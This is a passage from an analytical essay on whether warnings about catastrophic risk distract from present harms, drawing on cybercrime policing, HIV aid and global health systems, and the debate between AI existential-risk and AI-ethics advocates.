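The American figures are less useful. Panetta's $3 billion was about 30 times the roughly $100 million that Anderson and colleagues thought federal agencies spent on enforcement against cybercrime. The 2020 budget request included $17.4 billion for cybersecurity, of which $9.6 billion was for the Defense Department, $1.9 billion for Homeland Security and about $0.9 billion for the Justice Department. The 2020 figures leave out some classified programs, and the Justice Department's amount combines spending on catching criminals, hunting foreign spies and protecting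 the department's own computers.

No published American data series separates the policing of online fraud from other cyber work for long enough to estimate what resources fraud policing would have received without the warnings. Even a clear decline would be hard to attribute to them, because the FBI had already moved many fraud investigators to counterterrorism. And if Congress had given Cyber Command less money, it might well have spent the difference on ships rather than on policing fraud.

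### Later attacks on infrastructure

Several events after Panetta's speech made the warnings look more reasonable. In December 2015 Russian hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity companies, opened circuit breakers remotely and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored it by hand within about six hours, which supports Lawson's point about resilience. Since 2022 Russian missiles have done far more damage to Ukraine's grid than Russian hackers have.

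NotPetya was more costly. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid this destructive program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies worldwide. The shipping firm Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The 2019 cost study treats NotPetya as a borderline case because a state released it and many of the companies it hurt were bystanders. A single attack of that size can cause greater losses than years of some common scams. An average taken from quiet years may therefore be badly misleading, as in the break-even analysis of counterterrorism spending.

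In February 2024 American agencies and their allies announced that Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies. In some cases the hackers had kept access for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. China denied this.

Brito and Watkins had dismissed similar reports from 2009 because the sources were anonymous officials. The 2024 announcement is much closer to the evidence they asked for, since it came from named sources and described the hackers' methods in enough detail for companies to search their own networks. It does not prove that the 2009 reports were accurate, and the hackers' purpose is still an inference.

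None of these attacks caused the mass deaths and national paralysis that Panetta meant by a "cyber Pearl Harbor." The critics were right that officials had described the worst case with far more confidence than their evidence justified, but less right to treat the danger to infrastructure as mostly speculation.

### Ransomware and shared defenses

The best-known cyberattack on American infrastructure came from ordinary criminals. In May 2021 a ransomware gang locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution and paid a $4.4 million ransom. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of gas stations ran dry. In February 2024 another gang attacked Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims, leaving hospitals and pharmacies across the country unable to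 collect payments. The attack cost its parent company about $3 billion, roughly 250 times the FBI's figure for all ransomware losses that year.

An official who ranks infrastructure attacks above crime, as Panetta did, would have trouble classifying either case. Both gangs used stolen passwords to enter through remote-access systems that did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. This cheap precaution helps against extortionists and foreign armies alike, and baseline standards usually include it. The Senate blocked the bill Panetta supported in 2012, partly because business groups feared regulation. The final version relied on voluntary standards, so it might not have protected Colonial. Still, Panetta's warning of catastrophe was an argument for rules that would also have reduced crime.

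The military has also fought cybercrime, and law enforcement has countered foreign spies. In 2020 Cyber Command disrupted TrickBot, a criminal botnet that ransomware gangs used, because officials feared an attack on the election. The FBI later obtained a court order to remove malicious software from hundreds of old routers in American homes and small offices, which Volt Typhoon had been using to hide its activity. Spies, like criminals, evidently depend on botnets. Anderson and colleagues had recommended pursuing the people who run these networks because so many kinds of crime rely on them.

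The two aims can still conflict. The National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence, found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for spying for years instead of reporting it to Microsoft. Someone obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. A month later, North Korean hackers used the tool in the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and led to thousands of cancelled appointments. The NotPetya attack used the same tool in June. Microsoft had released a fix in March, after the agency finally warned the company, but many hospitals had not installed it.

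## Disease programs and general health care in global aid

Health aid has much better data than cybercrime, because donors report what they give and household surveys record whether children have had their vaccines. It also differs from most of the earlier cases because both sides are worried about immediate harms. AIDS was killing about two million people a year in the mid-2000s, and critics complained that AIDS funding was hurting care for other patients.

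A vertical program fights one disease with its own money, staff and supplies. The alternative, health system strengthening, pays for what all care depends on, such as clinics, nurses' salaries and drug deliveries. *General Primary Care*, by Tollman, Doherty and Mulligan, describes vertical programs as especially useful for eradication campaigns. The smallpox campaign was the great success, but the malaria campaign, which began in the 1950s, failed to eradicate the disease. The historian Cueto writes that by the early 1970s critics were attacking the vertical approach behind it. Perhaps half the world's people had no access to health care, and mosquito spraying did not meet other medical needs, such as care during childbirth.

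### Alma-Ata and the reply

In September 1978, government delegates met in Alma-Ata, Soviet Kazakhstan, for the International Conference on Primary Health Care. Their *Declaration of Alma-Ata* (1978) set the goal that by 2000 everyone should be healthy enough to lead a productive life. They planned to reach it through primary health care, which included at least clean water, sanitation, nutrition, maternal care, vaccination, essential drugs and treatment of common diseases. The delegates also made a distraction argument, saying that the world was spending a considerable part of its resources on weapons and that disarmament could release some of those resources for health.

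The best-known reply appeared the next year and was reprinted as Walsh and Warren's *Selective Primary Health Care* (1980). The paper called the goal "above reproach" but unaffordable. The World Bank had estimated that basic care for the poor in developing countries would cost $5.4–9.3 billion by 2000, which covered buildings, equipment and training but not salaries or new supplies of drugs. Nobody knew how many deaths the clinics would prevent.

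Walsh and Warren proposed ranking diseases by how common, deadly and disabling they were, and by how cheaply health workers could control them. Malaria came first because it killed about a million African children a year and could be fought with spraying and cheap drugs. Lassa fever killed a larger share of its victims, 30–66% in the few known outbreaks, but there was no practical way to prevent it. Roundworm infected a billion people but killed very few. Respiratory infections were a leading cause of death but got only medium priority because the remedies were expensive or unproven. Their package included a few vaccines, malaria treatment, oral rehydration for diarrhea and encouragement of breastfeeding.

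This argument supported cheap remedies, and it did not obviously extend to AIDS. In 2000 the drugs that control HIV cost more than $10,000 a year per patient, and patients need them for life. The later HIV programs were vertical, but HIV treatment would have ranked low on these criteria until generic drugs cut the price to a few hundred dollars a year.

### HIV money after 2000

Two new funders changed the scale of HIV aid. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began work in 2002, and the US government started the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) in 2003. According to *‘Show me the money’*, an analysis of American health aid, HIV funding in Uganda and Ethiopia in 2003 and 2004 exceeded the government's whole health budget. Rwanda received $47 million for HIV, which about 3% of its people had, and $18 million for malaria, its leading cause of death.

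*The history of AIDS exceptionalism* describes the backlash that followed. Roger England argued in the *British Medical Journal* that HIV received far more aid than its share of the world's disease could justify. His second complaint, that the programs were undermining health systems, is the only one about displacement.

In 2008, the political scientist Jeremy Shiffman made the first serious attempt to check whether other health aid had suffered as HIV funding grew. Shiffman compared donors' funding for HIV, population programs, health systems and other infectious diseases from 1992 to 2005. HIV's share had grown rapidly while population aid stagnated, but total health and population aid had quadrupled. Shiffman concluded that HIV had probably displaced some other aid, and that the growth in the total had softened the effect. The American data in *'Show me the money'* look similar. HIV money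 seems to have been largely additional, since total health aid rose along with it. The shares for health systems and reproductive health fell, but a smaller share of a growing total does not by itself mean less money.

The estimate depends heavily on whose figures one uses. *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non-HIV priority services in Zambia* reports that HIV received just over 3% of the world's health aid in 1990 and either 23% or 47% in 2007, depending on the source. According to *Evolution and patterns of global health financing 1995–2014*, total health aid grew by 4.6% a year in the 1990s and 11.3% a year in the 2000s. Suppose that without the HIV programs, total health aid would have kept growing at 4.6% a year, with 3% of it going to HIV. The table sets total health aid in 2000 at 100 and compares the 23% and 47% shares for 2007.

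| HIV's share in 2007 | HIV aid | Other health aid | Other aid without HIV programs | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 49 | 163 | 133 | −0.6 |
| 47% | 99 | 112 | 133 | 0.2 |

With the lower share, other health aid rose above its old trend, but with the higher share it lost about 20 cents for each dollar of HIV aid. The choice of database is therefore enough to change the sign. Neither rate is very reliable, because aid might have sped up anyway after 2000, when governments adopted the Millennium Development Goals for reducing poverty and disease.

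*The Impact of the AIDS Pandemic on Health Services in Africa* (Case and Paxson, 2009) quotes the World Bank's own evaluators, who found that the Bank's total lending for health, nutrition and population changed little between 1997 and 2007 but shifted sharply towards infectious diseases, particularly AIDS. This looks much more like reassignment of existing funds.

### A regression on 44 countries

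Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011), in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, looked for displacement within countries. They used data on aid paid out between 1991 and 2007 to 44 countries that all had HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and weak health systems. They used a regression to test whether a country whose HIV aid rose unusually fast received less aid than expected for its other health problems in the same year or the next. The regression controls for lasting differences between countries and for anything that affected all of them in the same year.

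HIV aid had no significant effect on aid for tuberculosis or on "other" health aid. Aid for the general health sector fell by about 0.09% for each 1% rise in HIV aid, which is a small loss in money. If a country receives $40 million for HIV and $20 million for its health sector, a 10% rise in HIV aid adds $4 million and reduces health sector aid by about $180,000, a displacement rate of about 0.045.

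Lordan and colleagues found that a 1% rise in HIV aid was followed a year later by an 11% fall in malaria aid, an effect they call large and worrying. The estimate is too large to believe. It implies that a country whose HIV aid rose by 10% would lose nearly two thirds of its malaria aid, and one whose HIV aid doubled would lose 99.9%. Yet HIV aid doubled in many countries during those years, in some more than once, and malaria was among the fastest-growing purposes of health aid. The same regression found no significant effect on malaria aid in the year HIV aid rose. Rising HIV aid may have caused a real loss of malaria aid, but this estimate can't be used to judge how much.

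When Lordan and colleagues kept only the cases where no more than 1% of adults had HIV, none of the effects remained statistically significant. They find this somewhat reassuring because it suggests that donors do not abandon other diseases merely because HIV is fashionable. However, most of the estimates were still negative, and a smaller sample makes any effect harder to detect.

Another limitation is that the method can only detect losses that fell harder on countries with more HIV money. If donors had cut malaria aid everywhere in 2004 to pay for HIV drugs, all 44 countries would have lost money together, and the regression would have attributed the loss to the year instead of to HIV aid. The method therefore can't settle whether HIV aid as a whole was additional to other health aid.

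### The epidemic and the aid

Health care was getting worse in much of Africa. Case and Paxson combined 41 household surveys from 14 African countries, in which mothers described the care they and their children had received for births between 1988 and 2005. They then compared 119 regions, where the share of adults with HIV ranged from almost zero to more than a tenth.

Health care deteriorated most in the regions where HIV prevalence rose most. In a region where prevalence grew by 10 percentage points, the chance of having a trained attendant at a birth fell by 14 percentage points on average. Children born there in 2005 were almost 30 percentage points less likely to be vaccinated against polio and measles than if HIV had never arrived. In Malawi, the share of pregnant patients who said a clinic had tested their blood fell from 54% in 1995 to 20% in 2005.

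The HIV programs cannot be the main reason that high-HIV and low-HIV regions diverged, although these figures alone might suggest it. The divergence began in the mid-1990s, when there was very little HIV aid. As late as 2003, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking HIV drugs, compared with more than two million in 2007.

Case and Paxson also tested other explanations. Families in high-HIV regions had not become noticeably poorer, judging by whether they owned things like radios and bicycles. Mothers there complained no more than others about distance or cost. HIV-positive mothers were slightly more likely than others to get care in pregnancy, so they were not avoiding care. The remaining explanation is that clinics had too few staff or were using their staff for AIDS patients. At two Zambian hospitals, yearly deaths among female nurses rose from 2 per 1,000 in the early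 1980s to about 27 per 1,000 around 1990.

The study's main weakness is that it has only one measurement of HIV prevalence for each region, from the latest survey. The main estimates assume that prevalence rose in a straight line from zero in 1980. A model without this assumption gave broadly similar results, but another problem in southern and eastern Africa in the 1990s could still account for part of the decline.

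Donors sent the most HIV money to places where care was already collapsing, and any test of the aid has to account for that. Suppose vaccination coverage in one country is falling by two points a year because nurses are dying. After HIV aid arrives, the decline slows to one point a year. Coverage in a neighboring country with little HIV and no aid stays level. After five years of aid, coverage has fallen five points in the first country and not at all in the second. A simple comparison would suggest that the aid lowered coverage by five points, but without it coverage would have fallen by ten.

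Grépin (2012), *HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed the delivery of different non-HIV services*, studied sub-Saharan Africa from 2003 to 2010, while the aid was being given. In some countries HIV aid crowded out childhood vaccination, most severely where health workers were scarcest. This is the best evidence that HIV aid did harm, because a shortage of staff would produce that pattern. Some maternal services, such as blood tests in pregnancy, may have improved. The gain in blood tests is weaker evidence of a wider benefit, because HIV programs test pregnant women's blood to protect their babies, and some of these "non-HIV" tests may have been part of the HIV program.

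Records from individual clinics are more encouraging. *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non-HIV priority services in Zambia* followed 39 health facilities from 2004 to 2007 and found that family planning and antenatal visits tended to grow in the same places as HIV services. This may be because busy, well-run clinics expanded all their services. The clinics also ran out of other important drugs more often than HIV drugs, which had a better-funded supply.

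Samb, Evans and colleagues reviewed the existing evidence on behalf of the World Health Organization (WHO) and added 15 new studies in *An assessment of interactions between global health initiatives and country health systems* (2009). They judged that the debate had until then rested mostly on speculation and anecdote. They found a complex mixture of effects and recommended ways for disease programs and health systems to strengthen each other. Mark Dybul, a co-author, had run PEPFAR until January 2009, so critics of the program might not have regarded the review as neutral, but its conclusion is close to the one Grépin reached three years later.

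### Nurses, laboratories and ministries of finance

A vertical program can harm general care most directly by hiring away its health workers. An American-funded HIV project can pay a nurse far more than a ministry of health can, and training another nurse takes years. Patients at the clinic the nurse leaves get less care even if its budget is unchanged. This is why vaccination can fall while the displacement rate in dollars is close to zero, and why the effect Grépin found was strongest where health workers were already scarce.

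Governments can also withdraw their own money. Developing countries roughly doubled their domestic spending on health between 1995 and 2006, but governments that received more health aid spent less of their own money than they otherwise would have. A widely quoted range for the reduction was 43 cents to $1.14 for each dollar of aid. Later reanalyses found that this range depended on a few outliers and on guesses for missing data. The money was not necessarily wasted. A finance minister might reasonably move it from clinics to schools, even though the donor wanted the aid to add to health spending.

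HIV programs can also help other patients. Laboratories equipped for HIV work can test for tuberculosis or anemia, and trucks that deliver HIV drugs can carry vaccines. HIV treatment keeps nurses alive and frees hospital beds. If staff deaths were a large part of what went wrong in the 1990s, keeping staff alive may have been the greatest benefit of HIV funding for other patients, and even a program aimed only at HIV would have provided it.

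Some programs deliberately use money meant for specific diseases to build general health services. Public health writers call this the diagonal approach, a term that the Mexican health official Jaime Sepúlveda popularized for Mexico's child health programs. Malawi used money from the Global Fund and the British government to raise the pay of public health workers by about half and to train more of them, whatever disease they treated. The number of health professionals grew from 5,453 in 2004 to 8,369 in 2009. Rwanda used a Global Fund grant to pay health insurance premiums for poor people, who could then see a nurse about any health problem. *Alma Ata 30 years* (2011) reports that by the thirtieth anniversary of the Alma-Ata declaration, the debate was moving from choosing between vertical and horizontal care to combining the strengths of both.

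The diagonal approach addresses the cause of the staffing problem by funding more nurses instead of competing for the existing ones. It also requires donors to spend HIV money on results that are hard to report to a legislature as HIV results.

### The cuts of 2025 as a reverse test

On 24 January 2025 the US government ordered its foreign aid programs to stop work. It later allowed some "life-saving" services to continue, including HIV treatment, but in March it announced that it was cancelling 83% of US Agency for International Development (USAID) programs. Several European donors also cut their aid. According to *The perceived impacts of United States foreign development assistance reductions*, total health aid fell by an estimated 22% from 2024 to 2025.

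If HIV programs had been taking nurses that general care needed, as critics of HIV aid argued, then closing the programs should have freed nurses and improved general care. If the programs had instead been supporting general care, closing them should have made it worse.

So far there is no sign of an improvement. The clearest account is *Global Aid Cuts and Local Health Consequences in Nakivale Refugee Settlement, Uganda*, which draws on interviews with health workers. Whole departments for HIV and tuberculosis closed, and the outpatient and maternity departments took over part of their work, which gave general staff more to do. Workers also reported losses in vaccination, maternal care and contraception, and a sharp rise in malnutrition after the World Food Programme reduced its supplements.

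*Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* reports on a survey answered by 76 clinics and programs in 32 countries in June and July 2025. Of these, 47% reported disruption to HIV services, 47% to the general running of the clinic and 34% to laboratories. Only 14% of those with disrupted HIV services said that everything was back to normal. The laboratory figure matters most for general health care, because other patients often use the same laboratories. However, all the clinics belonged to an international research network and may have been better prepared than ordinary ones.

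The 2025 cuts are a poor test of whether HIV aid had harmed general care. They also hit malaria, family planning, nutrition and maternal health, so general care would have suffered even if HIV money had never helped it. They happened within days, whereas HIV projects hired nurses away from public clinics over years in the 2000s. And a nurse who loses a job with an HIV project can return to a public clinic only if the ministry can pay another salary, which many can't, so dismissing nurses may not repair the damage done by hiring them away. The cuts are therefore evidence against the hope that reducing HIV aid would quickly help other patients, but they do not refute Grépin's finding that the growth of that aid led some children to miss vaccinations.

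### Measured losses and modeled deaths

HIV services themselves suffered. For *Taking the Pulse of PEPFAR* (2026), the American AIDS research foundation amfAR surveyed groups that had delivered services with PEPFAR money. *US actions harm global efforts to prevent and treat HIV* (Ungar, 2026) reports that 166 groups in 46 countries replied, nearly a quarter of those contacted. Cancelled grants had closed more than 1,700 clinics and other sites and eliminated more than 16,000 full-time jobs. Most groups reported disruption to treatment, testing and the protection of babies from infection, even though the US government had ordered them to continue these services. Groups that had already collapsed probably did not reply, and some that still had American funding may have stayed silent to protect it, so the true losses could be larger or smaller.

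The cuts seem to have hurt prevention and services for high-risk groups most. Researchers at LSE and Duke University found severe and lasting declines in services for vulnerable groups in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Treatment held up better. *Sustaining HIV/AIDS treatment efforts in wake of cuts* (Roeder, 2026) reported in March that fewer people had dropped out of treatment so far than researchers had predicted.

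The cuts also damaged the records. Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze*, explain that PEPFAR's official results for 2025 contained only the last quarter of the year. They could study all four quarters, across 31,628 facilities, only because someone had earlier released the full data by accident. A facility that stopped reporting may have closed, or it may only have lost the clerk who filled in the forms.

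The very large death tolls in news reports come from models. *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance* projects 4.1 million additional AIDS deaths (range 1.6 to 6.6 million) in 55 countries between 2025 and 2030. This assumes that all American funding stops and nobody replaces any of it, which has not happened. *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* projects about 14 million additional deaths from all causes by 2030. It also cites an online tracker that had attributed about 193,000 deaths to the cuts by mid-April 2025, at 103 an hour. The tracker's figures are also estimates rather than counts of actual deaths.

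Such projections are useful warnings about how much was at stake, but they should not be added to the measured losses or mistaken for them. Bilinski, Ciaranello and colleagues declined to estimate the effect of the cuts on HIV transmission from mothers to babies, and *The Delivery Disconnect* (2026) explains why they could not model it. New infections among children had fallen from about 490,000 in 2005 to 120,000 in 2024 as treatment reached most pregnant women with HIV.

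### The new American strategy

In September 2025 the State Department published its America First Global Health Strategy, which repeats some of the old criticism of vertical programs. According to the strategy, American aid had built parallel systems for buying and delivering drugs and keeping records, and only about 40% of the money went to supplies and frontline health workers. Its stated aims are to protect Americans from outbreaks, to keep paying for those supplies and workers at first, and to hand responsibility to national governments over several years. The strategy still concentrates on a few diseases, chiefly HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and polio.

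The main instrument is a series of agreements with individual governments. *Trump's Bilateral Agreements Reshape Global Health Funding* (2026), by Public Citizen, an American advocacy group critical of the administration, examines these agreements. In the first, in December 2025, the United States offered Kenya up to $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya promised to raise its own health spending by $850 million. Such promises, if kept, are a sensible answer to the fear that aid lets governments withdraw their own funds.

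The administration also said it would prioritize ending the transmission of HIV from mothers to babies. Kent (2026), in *The Trump administration said it would prioritize ending mother-to-child HIV transmission*, reports that health workers say the administration instead cut services to prevent it. Theopista Masenge, a pediatrician, was introducing new treatments for children with HIV at a hospital in Mbeya, Tanzania, when the order to stop work came.

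Moving HIV nurses and laboratories into national health services is close to what supporters of the diagonal approach wanted, but they expected the money to move too. A ministry that takes over HIV nurses as the American grants shrink has to pay them from the same budget as its vaccinators. General care could then lose money to HIV, which mostly did not happen while donors were paying.

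## Direct tests of the distraction argument in AI

Researchers could check the complaints about HIV aid against donors' accounts and household surveys, but the records on AI are much thinner. One good set of experiments measures how extinction headlines affect readers' opinions. Critics worry at least as much about the effect on lawmakers, funders and research institutes, but the evidence there is limited to scattered counts and a few individual cases.

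### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a catastrophic threat, a second read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not tone.

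Participants then rated existential risks and present harms in up to three ways: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

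| Rating of present harms | Scale | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

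A p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment corrects for testing many outcomes. Only the first change, an increase, is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

The awkward result is the second experiment's fall of 0.42 points in rated impact, which only just missed the threshold. The third experiment did not reproduce it. The third estimate's unadjusted p-value suggests a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points among Americans is unlikely. But half the participants in the second experiment were British and none in the third were, so an effect confined to Britain is still possible.

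Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, which is unsurprising because AI bias and misinformation already exist. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd if they had human extinction in mind, and it suggests that a ten-point scale understates very large differences.

These experiments are good evidence against a finite pool of worry about AI, and they agree with most of the surveys from the pandemic. They are much weaker evidence about editors, officials and funders. Participants read a few headlines once and could rate every risk highly, but an editor who puts an extinction story on the front page has to leave something else off it, perhaps a story about biased hiring software. The experiments did not test that trade-off, because the control group read no headlines. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic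 Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones, which is a more careful claim than the article's title.

### Which warnings persuade people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least.

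Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk had the lowest average. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so wording matters a good deal. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme.

The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organizations that want the public to demand AI regulation, and they advise talking about jobs and children. This advice is useful to a campaigner who can place only one advertisement. The results also make it harder to believe that talk of extinction easily drives present harms out of people's minds, since it usually loses in direct comparisons. But the method measures only relative appeal, so existential messages could have come last even if all 18 messages made people more willing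 to act. The test also didn't require anyone to sign or pay for anything.

Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to teenagers' suicides.

### Grunewald's five kinds of evidence

In late 2023 Grunewald, an AI governance researcher, made the first serious attempt to test the distraction argument with evidence other than surveys. The analysis covers policy, searches, social media followers, grants and a comparison with environmentalism. Grunewald sympathized more with the existential-risk side but was candid about the analysis's weaknesses.

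The main policy, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most dangerous models. Joy Buolamwini, who had complained that month about diverted legislative attention, called it "quite comprehensive". At the British AI Safety Summit a few days later, however, three of the four roundtables on risks were about subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald counts this as only weak evidence of crowding out, because an international meeting has good reason to discuss dangers that no country can handle alone.

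Grunewald estimated how interest in existential risk affected Google searches for 14 topics, people and organizations connected with present harms. The model assumes that general interest in AI drives both kinds of search, and that the other influences on each are unrelated. Ten of the 14 estimates could not be distinguished from zero. Two were positive, for the linguist Emily Bender and for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League. Grunewald singles out copyright as the exception, where a rise of one standard deviation in existential-risk searches went with a fall of 0.3. But the estimate for "AI ethics" was also negative, at −0.1, with a margin of error that excludes zero.

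The two negative results are weak evidence because the model's assumption is implausible. If novelists sue an AI company in a week when extinction happens to be out of the news, people search for copyright, and the model would count this as competition between the two topics. The model also implies that interest in existential risk slightly reduced searches for Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on that risk. The positive results are weak evidence too. Searches for copyright and AI ethics rose strongly after the spring of 2023, but they might have risen more without the extinction debate.

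Prominent AI ethics advocates gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring. But people can follow a new account without unfollowing another, and ChatGPT was bringing new readers to everyone who wrote about AI.

Grants are better evidence because donors have to choose what to fund. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. These are a handful of grants from two foundations already committed to such work, and the foundations may have spent months preparing the decisions they made in the summer of 2023.

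Climate campaigners, like people who warn about AI risk, have been accused of distracting from smaller problems, as the long dispute over adaptation shows. Grunewald was right to doubt the claim that nobody accuses them of this.

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on this analysis when they conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. They cite it both as "suggestive" evidence that a focus on existential risk can amplify attention to other risks and as a challenge to the distraction argument's conclusion. It supports the challenge better than the amplification claim. If talk of extinction had quickly and severely reduced work on present harms, some of Grunewald's indicators should have fallen, and they mostly rose. But none of them shows what would have happened without that talk, so they cannot establish amplification or rule out a moderate loss. One of Swoboda's co-authors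 works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

After Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticizing AI hype, wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier, for other reasons. He distinguished between distracting individuals and distracting the coalitions that influence policy, and thought neither had happened. His main example was again Biden's executive order, from which both camps had gained.

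### Laws from 2024 to 2026

President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, which was a loss for both camps. The table lists some of the main decisions since 2024. A dash means the decision was not mainly about that kind of risk.

| Date | Decision | Present harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Colorado passes a law against discrimination by AI systems | Gain | – |
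| September 2024 | California's governor signs bills on deepfakes and vetoes one on the largest models | Gain | Loss |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's executive order | Loss | Loss |
| May 2025 | The US bans publishing sexual deepfakes without consent | Gain | – |
| September 2025 | California requires safety frameworks from developers of the most advanced models | – | Gain |
| October 2025 | California regulates companion chatbots | Gain | – |
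| December 2025 | New York passes its own law on the most advanced models | – | Gain |
| July 2026 | The EU bans "nudification" apps and delays its high-risk rules | Gain and loss | – |

If the two kinds of law competed strongly for legislators' time, a gain for one should often come with a loss for the other. California fit that pattern in 2024, but the bill that failed was the one on catastrophic risk. A year later, the same governor signed laws of both kinds within about two weeks. Colorado legislators postponed their state's law before it took effect, but mostly in response to businesses that found it burdensome.

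The EU applied its AI Act's rules on extreme risks first and postponed many of its rules on discrimination. Duties for developers of the most capable models began in August 2025. The Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, credit and policing, are among the strongest anywhere against present harms. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, had postponed these rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

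A critic would predict that order, but the official reasons for it were that the technical standards companies needed were late and that European governments wanted to reduce the burden on business. The same amendment added a ban on apps that produce fake nude images of real people and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which has applied since 2 December 2026. Lawmakers distracted by extinction risk would be unlikely to add such a ban. Sexual deepfakes have identifiable victims and almost no defenders, while rules on hiring software cost many companies money. That difference probably explains more of the lawmakers' choices than any competition with existential risk does.

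### Money and news coverage

Nobody seems to publish yearly funding totals for work on present AI harms and work on existential risk using the same definitions. The available announcements show growth in both. Ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms in November 2023, and ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, committed $500 million over five years to a similar effort in October 2025. Open Philanthropy, long the largest donor to work on existential risk, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research in early 2025.

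These donors are mostly different institutions with different aims. If Open Philanthropy had never heard of existential risk, it would probably have spent the money on malaria or farm animal welfare, not on algorithmic bias. Displacement is more likely in public funding, but the clearest loss there had another cause. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for research on misinformation and diversity because the Trump administration objected to the subjects.

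News coverage does not fit the distraction argument well either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared the risks in news articles with those in research papers and found that journalists emphasized tangible harms to society more than researchers did. Malicious use ranked second in the news and third in the papers. Misinformation, which ranked seventh in the papers, was also more prominent in the news. The study compares journalists with researchers, so it does not show whether stories about bias became rarer when extinction was in the headlines.

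### The British institute's change of name

The strongest candidate for a case of displacement comes from the UK's AI Safety Institute. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in 2023, he said its work would range from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most serious dangers. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

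The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who feared that a range of harms would go unaddressed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that the agency's change of focus left the people affected by AI with fewer ways to challenge the agency's work.

Ministers said little had changed. In *AI Security Institute* (2025), a statement to Parliament, Kyle said that the new name reflected the team's long-standing priorities and that the department dealt with bias elsewhere, such as through its Fairness Innovation Challenge. Fortune (2025) reports that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, similarly said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the institute had little work on bias to lose, but Sunak's promise was misleading. The government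 also put far less money into the challenge, launching it with up to £400,000, compared with an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute.

The institute kept working on some present harms. Kyle created a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six risk areas, including manipulation by AI and AI's effects on society, and the institute has since reported that over a third of British citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. Fraud therefore received more attention and bias less. Research on AI systems escaping human control also continued, which makes the case look like displacement.

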